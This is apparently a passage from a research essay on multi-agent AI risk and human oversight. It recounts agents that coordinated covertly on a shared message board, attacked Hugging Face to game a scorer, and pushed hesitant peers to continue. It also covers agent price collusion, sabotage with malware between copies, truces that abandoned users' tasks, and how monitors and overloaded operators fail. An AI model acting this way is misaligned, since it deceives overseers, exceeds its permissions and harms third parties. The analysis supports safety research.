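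Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and that it could leave them messages there, so it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

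The agents had done this before. They began leaving each other messages during training in May, and OpenAI erased those messages in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage. The people leading the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

On the new message board, agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents claimed ownership of jobs, asked others to hold off, and sometimes vetoed a plan. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the others could learn from the result. Agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

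Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. Agents had found a way to work out the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained that way. Of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

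These numbers are approximate because AI agents did the sorting, the investigators had little time to check it, and the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's account, published the same day, still describes looking up solutions as a primary cause. In any case, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

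### How much the interaction explains

On the rival reading, the Hugging Face incident was ordinary misalignment in a very large number of agents. OpenAI's findings strongly support this. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced it. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public models. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The agents were therefore not safe to begin with, so the incident can't show that safe agents make an unsafe group.

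Large numbers also make rare faults likely. If each agent has a probability *p* of doing something harmful, and *N* agents act independently, the probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

At *p* = 0.1%, this is 63% for 1,000 agents and almost 100% for 10,000. No agent needs to influence another.

The agents on the message board were also unusual. Anderson concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack joined in, but that is weak evidence of what a typical agent would have done.

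Even so, scale and selection don't explain everything. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so only a group could learn how an answer had fared, because some members submitted answers while others waited to learn the outcome. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones alone.

Agents also affected each other's willingness to continue. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

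Peers could also restrain an agent. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent didn't send it.

Other evidence that groups are more capable is mixed. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 weaknesses in open-source software using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the areas where the researchers had told the separate agents to look. Inside those areas, the two methods did about equally well per token. Anderson replies that coordination matters more in a real attack, where acting in parallel gives defenders less time to respond.

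Most plausibly, the agents' own faults made them willing to cheat, and the message board let them get much further and helped some of them overcome their doubts. The evidence about doubts is anecdotal, because nobody has run the same agents with and without the board. The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, which would mean the training had changed how each agent behaved even when it was supposed to be alone.

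Interaction seems to explain less of the Mythos 5 incident. Copies of the model used accounts that other copies had created, but one agent could have pressured the maintainer by itself.

Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it will recruit more, and persistent groups will be the ones that survive attempts to remove them. This is plausible, but the Hugging Face group only weakly supports it. The agents recruited each other after getting stuck, as he would expect, but even with hundreds of members, the group was still trying to pass a test.

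### Prices, queues and turf wars

Some failures, such as collusion between sellers, require more than one agent. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, by punishing a rival that undercut them.

Anthropic has since seen similar behaviour in language models. It put three to eight agents in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. A seller can win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, so competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public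 listings.

The first version is partly a failure of the individual agents. Most countries prohibit competing companies from agreeing on minimum prices, and a developer could test whether a single agent accepts such an offer. The second version is a better example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. Each agent looked at public prices and set its own, as any shop does, but customers still lost the benefit of competition.

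Shared resources cause similar trouble. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models manage resources such as a fishery. Most groups overused the resource until it collapsed, though groups that could talk did better. In a newer experiment, Anthropic's agents had to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this would have been a minor nuisance. The agents had the same kind of problem as the ten owners with a shared well. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, if they are willing to use it.

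Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions conflicted. Three copies of a model had to translate the same program, each into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they typically assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive malware, and some locked the others out.

Testing one copy alone could not have revealed this, because it would have had no one to sabotage. But the sabotage was bad behaviour by each agent, and some models behaved better than others. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These results support fixing the individual agent, provided that developers test it alongside other agents. Better models aren't a complete solution, though, because the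 Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

A truce is also not always what the operators wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had given them. An agent that compromises easily may avoid starting a turf war but bargain away its operator's instructions. Training also affects how agents behave in groups. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out when training Opus 4.8.

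### When copies share an error

People often ask several agents to check the same work, on the theory that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. This works if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss a fault is

0.1 × 0.1 + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

If the two reviewers are independent (*ρ* = 0), 1% of faults get past both. This rises to 5.5% at *ρ* = 0.5 and 10% at *ρ* = 1, the same as with one reviewer. Even a hundred perfectly correlated reviewers would catch no more faults than one, though their unanimous approval would look very reassuring.

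AI reviewers are far from independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and using models from different companies didn't remove it. Some of the overlap may come from the questions themselves, since a question with one very tempting wrong answer will lead people to the same mistake too.

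Copies of one model can make the same choices even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Agents that were free to write about anything repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

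Shared training also makes coordination easier. Hammond and colleagues' simulated drivers, for example, did much worse when they had learned different countries' rules. Whether similarity helps depends on whether agents need to match or to differ. When eighteen agents chose the same name without discussion, it was a nuisance because they needed separate names, but it would have been useful if they had been trying to find each other.

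The Hugging Face incident shows how the same ability can help agents do something their operator doesn't want. Agents that found the message board immediately understood how to use it, and two of them seem to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox. Similarity could also sometimes make a group safer. If the consultancy's agents had all refused the same jobs, no agent would have been willing to carry on.

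Anderson worries most that something in a shared environment, such as a message from another agent or a file they all read, could make many agents misbehave at once, even if they have no lasting bad goals. He wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another developer. That should help, but the study of 350 models suggests it won't make their errors independent. The danger of ideas spreading between agents is also uncertain. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found such spread easy to prevent at present, though he suspects realistic spread is hard to simulate.

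Disagreement doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each of the facts that would have changed their minds. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. To choose correctly, the members needed to trust a colleague who contradicted the majority. In another experiment, one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied, and the agent did better by trusting that source less. Making agents more trusting or more suspicious in general would therefore improve one result and worsen the other.

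### A comparison that would settle the matter

A good experiment would start with agents that have passed strict tests alone, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident probably wouldn't have. It would give them the same tasks and temptations, and the same total computing budget, in four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it adds to one agent working alone |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | – |
| Many agents that can't communicate | More chances for a rare fault to appear |
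| One agent that receives scripted messages from pretend peers | Social pressure |
| Many agents that communicate freely | Social pressure, shared information and division of labour |

If the agents that couldn't communicate did as much harm as those that could, the number of agents alone would explain the harm, as the rival reading holds. If scripted messages were enough to make a well-behaved agent misbehave, interaction would matter, but developers could find the fault, and perhaps correct it, by testing one agent at a time. If serious harm appeared only when real agents worked together, testing agents one at a time would not be enough. Researchers would also need to compare single agents with teams that did equally well at the task, to rule out that the teams were less ethical only because they were more effective. Repeating the experiment with a mix of models would show how much of the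 harm came from shared errors.

Developers currently do little of this. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in the reports that companies publish with their models: the simulated business competition, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI already has part of the experiment. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It could add a message board, real or scripted, and compare the results.

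## Whether human operators can play the part assigned to them

Even a well-tested team of agents will sometimes propose something harmful, and a person then has to stop it. Under the off-switch result, a well-meaning AI has reason to wait for her decision only if she notices the proposal, understands it and usually decides well. Researchers can test whether real people do this. Her accuracy when the AI is wrong is a better measure than her overall accuracy. A well-meaning AI proposes only what it thinks is good, so her veto helps only when the AI is mistaken.

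### What people add to an AI's judgement

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that human–AI teams frequently did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them was more likely to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise systems that keep improving.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, divided the work between people and an AI instead. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people hired online. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They kept its verdict if the confidence was above 62% and otherwise used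 a majority vote of several people. This combination was right 89.3% of the time. Choosing the cut-off on the same sentences slightly inflates the result, but the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

The whole gain came from 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and the people on 71.3%. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in those sentences. The rest, more than half, were in sentences it was confident about, which this method never shows to a person. The off-switch game has the same weakness, since an AI that is confidently wrong has no incentive to consult a person.

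Jain and colleagues also tested which kind of help people should get with the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only its search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right without significantly changing it when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combination reached 91.3%.

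Some of that last gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again, and unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over the study. By the end, the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked at oversight beyond fact-checking, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

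Shi and colleagues tried methods for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, but these achieved almost none of the gain possible from always choosing correctly. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pair. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always relying on the more accurate of the two. One reason is that confidence was a rather poor guide to which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

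AI assistance made people less accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, where their judgment was most needed. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI in random order, each with a short reason. Their accuracy on questions that Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about, and accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People did better on the questions the AI had got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5%), and a company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

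The results varied by task. Accuracy on questions about bias and fairness was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help. But people correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans when working alone, compared with 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other. These comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the differences, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that AI models found hard. Still, Jain led this study too and has spent years trying to make such combinations work, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

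### When advice makes a decision worse

It may seem odd that extra information could hurt, since a person can always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain this with a simple equation:

improvement from AI advice = value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it.

The value is how much a person who used the advice perfectly could reduce her expected loss, compared with using only what she already knew. If *H* is her own information, *A* is the AI's advice and *L* is the loss from a bad decision, they write the right-hand side as

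*v*(*A* | *H*) − E[*L*(*δ*\*(*H*, *A*), *δ̂*(*H*, *A*))],

where *δ*\* is the best possible decision and *δ̂* is the one she actually makes. The equation holds for squared error and some other common measures of loss. Neither term can be negative, but nothing stops the cost from exceeding the value, and then she would have done better without the AI.

People often misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a clinic manager has a forecast that demand for gloves next week will be 60 boxes above normal. Half of the variation in such forecasts is error, so her best estimate is 30 boxes above normal. Her assistant has read the same forecast and also reports 60. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she raises her estimate to 40. Because the assistant's report added no new information, the change increases her expected squared error by about 11%.

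The result depends on how much of the assistant's information she already had. If the assistant's forecast is exactly as reliable as hers, and her expected loss without it is 0.5, the model of Amin and colleagues gives:

| Share of the assistant's information she already had | Value of the information | Cost of misusing it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Half | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
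| Three quarters | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0.056 | −0.056 |

Two independent judgements can be much more informative together than either one alone. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both assess the patient independently and both flag it, the chance is 83.1%. This is a reason to keep a human reviewer's judgement independent, for example by having her decide before she sees the AI's answer.

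Amin and colleagues also conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the best decisions will eventually come from the AI alone. This follows from their model, which assumes that the AI's advice is an honest, if imperfect, signal. The model doesn't cover an AI whose goals differ from the operator's, and the possibility of such an AI is the main reason to have an overseer.

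### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

People might use an AI's advice better if it expressed its confidence in a way that fitted their own. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 participants played a card game in which they estimated the probability that a card was red, saw the AI's estimate, and then made a final guess. Closer agreement between the AI's confidence and the participants' own was associated with better decisions.

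Agreement here means that if both the person and the AI are more confident of red in one group of cases than in another, red is at least as likely in the first group. They don't have to give the same number. An AI's probabilities can be accurate on average and still fail this test, because they don't take into account what the person knows. Someone who sensibly trusted the AI more when it was more confident could then never make the best decisions.

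*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that agreement also makes it easier to learn when to trust the AI. If a person has 5 levels of confidence and the AI has 100, she may have to learn the right decision for each of 500 combinations. With perfect agreement, she needs to learn only 5 cut-offs, one for each of her own confidence levels. Tests on data from two studies of people suggest that imperfect agreement can help too.

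This works only if the operator finds out afterwards what the right decision was. A card player finds out at once, but a manager who rejects a supply contract may never learn whether it would have been a good one.

### One operator with many agents

In these experiments, people usually judged one item at a time, but an operator with a fleet of agents has a queue of items to judge. Software companies have the most experience with such queues, because programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before it is added to the code. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's "2x mandate", describes the difficulty.

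*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people review changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, a share that had held steady since early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share was below 30%.

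This is the closest thing to a measurement of one person running many agents, but it has limitations. The review rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so these people may work on projects with looser review habits. The numbers also count only reviews by somebody else, so they don't measure how carefully an operator read her agents' work before submitting it, or whether she read it at all.

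There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how many agents one person can supervise, and no single number could fit every kind of work. The operator's time sets an upper limit. If each agent sends a request every half hour, and checking a request takes three minutes, one person working without a break can keep up with ten agents. With 100 agents, she would receive 200 requests an hour and have time to check only 20.

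### When too few reviews make asking pointless

In the off-switch example, an AI that acted at once produced an average benefit of 2 per request, and one that waited for a perfect judge produced 6. Suppose the operator reviews a share *c* of the requests and approves the rest unread. Asking is then worth

6*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 + 4*c*,

which is 4*c* more than acting at once. If she reviews everything, the gain is 4. If she reviews 20 requests out of 200, *c* is 0.1 and the gain is only 0.4. Waiting also has a cost, since a late order may miss a discount. If the delay costs 0.5 per request, asking no longer pays:

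| Requests per hour | Share she reviews | Gain from asking, per request | Gain after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 40% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.4 | −0.1 |

An AI that cared only about her interests would stop asking at 200 requests an hour. Forcing it to ask wouldn't help much, because she would still approve 180 of the 200 requests unread. Rejecting the unread requests would be safer, but asking would then be worth only 6*c*, or 0.6, and most of the useful work would stop. Her mistakes further reduce the gain from asking. If she judges 10% of the reviewed requests wrongly, a review is worth 5 rather than 6, and the gain falls from 0.4 to 0.3 before counting any delay.

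Her 20 reviews add a total of 80 an hour, however many requests arrive. With 200 requests, the delays cost 100. If the agents asked about only 20 requests and acted on the others, the delays would cost 10, leaving her a net gain of 70. So an agent that asks selectively is worth more to her than one that always asks, especially if it picks the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The Oversight Game

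In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study when an agent should ask for oversight and when a human should provide it. At each step, a trained system, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action. The AI then chooses whether to go ahead (*play*) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so safety depends on whether the AI asks.

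Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the AI can't hurt the human. It makes two assumptions:

- *The players have a shared score.* Whenever either player changes strategy alone, that player's own result changes by exactly as much as the shared score does. Mathematicians call this a *potential game*.
- *The human doesn't benefit from the questions themselves.* The part of her result that lies outside the shared score doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking.

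Suppose the AI would gain 3 by playing instead of asking at some step. The shared score then rises by 3. The human's result changes by the same 3 plus the change in her private part. That change can't be negative, so she also gains at least 3.

This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, so anything that helps one helps the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ from a common one by up to *κ* at each step. An AI that benefits from playing could then reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4*κ* / (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.99, a difference of 0.05 per step permits a loss of 20.

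Their second result is more useful to an overloaded operator. They give both players a reward that penalises unsafe actions and applies a small penalty each time the AI asks or the human looks. If any pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making an unsafe action possible.

The test used 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services. One copy of a language model made the AI's choices, and another played the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human looked at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. The two copies had learned to coordinate without sending each other messages.

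The experiment shows that two programs can learn to focus oversight where it matters, but it leaves out most of what makes oversight hard for people. In these tasks, the next step was always safe when one program asked and the other looked, whereas in the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone misjudged about one in ten detailed unsafe plans, and nearly one in five with one kind of AI help. The game also penalizes the human for each look but doesn't limit how many she has time for. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that they still need to test the game with real overseers.

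### The case that better tools can keep up

A more hopeful view is that people are failing because their tools are poor. Attempts to build better ones have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues showed people several possible answers in random order, partly to help them notice when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. People with this help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people working alone. But the evidence-only version of the fact-checker shows that design matters, since the same AI helped or misled people depending on which part of its output they saw.

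Better interfaces could also help people give more feedback in the same amount of time. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes several for people who judge AI outputs during training. In one, a person ranks nine answers, which provides 36 comparisons at once. Another groups similar behaviours by a simulated robot so that people can compare whole groups. A third breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the ones that correspond. These interfaces should reduce the time needed to give training feedback, but they are less obviously useful for approving a pending payment.

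Some errors are easier to prevent than to catch. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give the example of a client who asks for a poster that will appeal to a five-year-old. The AI uses bright colours and cartoons, but she wanted less text and bolder shapes. They propose that the system show how it has interpreted the request, so that she can correct the interpretation instead of rejecting one poster after another. Similarly, a clinic manager who saw that her assistant had read "keep costs down" as allowing the clinic to run out of gloves could correct it once and avoid a hundred bad requests. This works only if the displayed interpretation is the one that guides the system, which Subramonyam and colleagues do not assume.

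In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a LessWrong discussion of the research with Jain, Bridgers suggests that people review principles instead of individual decisions. An AI would draft the principles it should follow, and people would criticise the draft. Their objections could reveal values or exceptions that they had forgotten to mention. One review of a principle can cover thousands of later decisions, so this deals with the shortage of time better than faster approvals would. An agent would still have to recognise cases that nobody thought of when writing the principles, and ask about them.

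Many programmers already use AI to help them review code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results don't show that this eliminates the problem of volume. They don't show that the AI help failed either, because developers with too much to review may be more likely to use it. But it does add some work, since 89% said they checked whether the AI's comments on a change were valid.

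Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind, has an $11 million grant to combine people and AI into better judges of AI outputs. One commenter objected that more accurate judging methods would also help companies make AI more capable. This could happen even if the methods work, and it would leave less time to get oversight right.

### An experiment on real operators

A company could settle much of this with its own staff. It would randomly assign operators to different numbers of agents and different kinds of AI help. It would plant some harmful requests among the ordinary ones, including a few that the AI assistant had confidently endorsed. It would then measure how many harmful requests the operators let through, how many good ones they blocked, and how long they took. The test should last for months, because practice changed which kind of help worked for the fact-checkers.

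The hopeful view would be right if operators with good tools still caught most of the endorsed but harmful requests at 200 requests an hour. If the share they caught fell as fast as the share they had time to read, the tools would not have solved the problem. The company should also run an AI monitor alone on the same requests. If the monitor caught just as many, the operator would not be helping to detect errors, though the agents would still need her to tell them what she wants.

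## What each view implies for research, companies and governments

Researchers, companies and governments have to act before experiments like this one can settle their disagreements. What they should do depends partly on which failure they expect and how much others are already doing to prevent it.

### Whether to solve intent alignment first

In Critch's production web, automated companies gradually use up what humans need to live because people fail to coordinate and their AI systems stop doing what people want. Rohin Shah compared it with a similar story in which the cause was a failure of intent alignment, and thought neither story would be very plausible if people prevented either failure. He guessed that, at the time, one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought it mattered more which of the two topics the researcher found more interesting.

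Christiano's objection to the production web also supports prioritizing alignment. If an aligned AI chief executive would warn its board and hand back control, solving alignment would remove much of the danger even if companies kept competing.

A simple model illustrates the disagreement over whether to prioritize alignment or coordination. Suppose disaster requires both to fail, and the chances of failure are independent, at 50% for alignment and 80% for coordination. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Cutting the chance of alignment failure by 10 percentage points lowers this to 32%, while the same cut for coordination lowers it only to 35%, so alignment is the better choice if both cuts take the same effort. But if so few people work on coordination that the same effort would cut its chance of failure by 20 points, the chance of disaster would fall to 30%, and coordination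 would be the better choice.

The two failures are probably not independent. Aligned advisers would tell governments the truth about an approaching danger, which should make coordination easier and favours Shah's priority. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger, who developed the delegation framework with Critch, gives a reason to worry about the opposite effect. A badly aligned system isn't useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, a range Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". His example is a system that would earn a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and almost all of the loss would fall on people outside the company. Partial progress on alignment could therefore increase the risk unless laws or agreements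 make developers bear more of that loss.

### The case for starting multi-agent work now

The main reason to start work now on how agents interact is that it is neglected. Companies have a commercial reason to make their assistants obey customers, but few customers will pay extra for an assistant that works well with other people's assistants. The work may also be slow, because shared standards for agents need the agreement of many companies and governments. Even the treaty on CFCs, which was relatively quick, took more than a decade.

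Multi-agent problems may also arise before researchers solve single-agent alignment. *Why multi-agent safety is important* argues that companies and states will release AI systems partly to collect data for improving them, and that problems between these systems would remain even if each was aligned. Jaques goes further by treating users as agents who respond to the model. On this view, even one model with one user is a multi-agent problem, so there is no single-agent stage to finish first.

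The incidents of 2026 support an early start, but they also show that warnings alone achieve little. Anderson notes that researchers had already predicted rogue swarms and attacks split into harmless pieces. The predictions were right, but developers still had no monitoring that could deal with them. Working monitors and tests are therefore more useful than lists of dangers, and they take longer to build.

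Research on cooperation between AI systems may also help them cooperate against people. Better ways for agents to verify each other's intentions would help them keep fair bargains, but could also remove the main obstacle to the alliance against humans that Ruthenis predicts.

This is a reason to choose projects carefully. Methods for detecting collusion, for example, should help people more than they help colluders. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for circular payments or signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. They would hide the exact thresholds from the agents, which could otherwise learn to stay just below them. But when sellers match prices only by watching public listings, as Anthropic's agents did, there are no secret messages to find. A regulator would have to decide whether the prices themselves were too high.

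### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues offer a detailed plan for governing many agents. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, so they propose four layers:

- *Market design* sets the rules for trade between agents, including what they can access, what they pay for harming others, and when trading stops.
- *Baseline agent safety* is the minimum standard for entering the market. Each agent has to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and be aligned by itself.
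- *Monitoring and oversight* looks for dangers that the rules didn't anticipate. AI tools follow the traffic between agents, and certified human overseers investigate and intervene.
- *Regulation* comes from outside the market and includes liability, insurance, safety standards, limits on concentrated power and international agreements.

The layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers stops 90% of harmful plans. If the failures are independent, one plan in 10,000 gets through (0.1<sup>4</sup>). But if one plan in 100 is disguised in a way that gets it past all four, at least 100 times as many get through. This could easily happen if several layers use language models as checkers, since models from different companies share many of their errors.

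### A gated market

The first layer that Tomašev and colleagues propose would separate the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Complete isolation would be safest but would prevent most economically valuable work, so they prefer a *permeable sandbox*, whose managers define, monitor and control every channel to the outside.

If a clinic's purchasing assistant used such a market, it would:

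1. get suppliers' catalogues through an approved gateway, because it couldn't browse the web
2. negotiate with the suppliers' agents inside the market
3. send the agreed order to a gate, where a person would check it
4. pay once that person had approved.

Firewalls would also divide the market internally. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway to call an agent with access to data.

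The paper calls the proposal's main weakness the *leakage problem*. The market is valuable because agents can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. The paper concedes that a highly capable system might manipulate the human checkers or send them more requests than they could handle. If each person can check 20 requests an hour, a market of 1,000 agents that each make one outside request an hour needs 50 people checking at all times.

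They recommend starting with narrow, easily controlled markets and testing several designs. This seems sensible, because even a closed environment can have channels that its managers don't know about, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### Identities tied to a legal owner

Every agent would need a permanent identity before it could trade. It would sign its messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key in a central directory. The directory would link this key to the person or company that legally owns the agent. If the clinic's orchestrator created another agent to negotiate, the clinic would be responsible for the new agent too.

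A lasting identity gives an agent a reputation to lose, and Tomašev and colleagues would also make agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had been malicious or negligent, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer caught one cheat in ten, the bond would have to exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large company could afford such bonds more easily than a small clinic.

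Knowing who owns each agent doesn't show which agent caused a harm. One proposal is to follow corporate law, which can hold a firm liable without identifying a guilty employee. This should work for a team of agents with one owner. It is less helpful when agents with different owners cause harm without breaking a rule, as when two clinics' assistants outbid each other for gloves and a third clinic finds none for sale. A dishonest owner could also register agents through a shell company that has a valid legal identity but no money to pay for damage.

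### A fee on redundant data

Agents can also harm each other by accident. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, other agents' searches become less accurate and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges people for the harm they cause others. A program would compare each new entry with the verified ones and charge a higher fee for closer matches.

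Suppose an exact copy of an entry costs the other users 10 cents in total, and the fee for adding an entry is 10 cents multiplied by the share of it that is redundant. If adding an entry is worth 2 cents to an agent, it will add one that is 10% redundant, for a fee of 1 cent, but not one that is 95% redundant, because the fee would be 9.5 cents.

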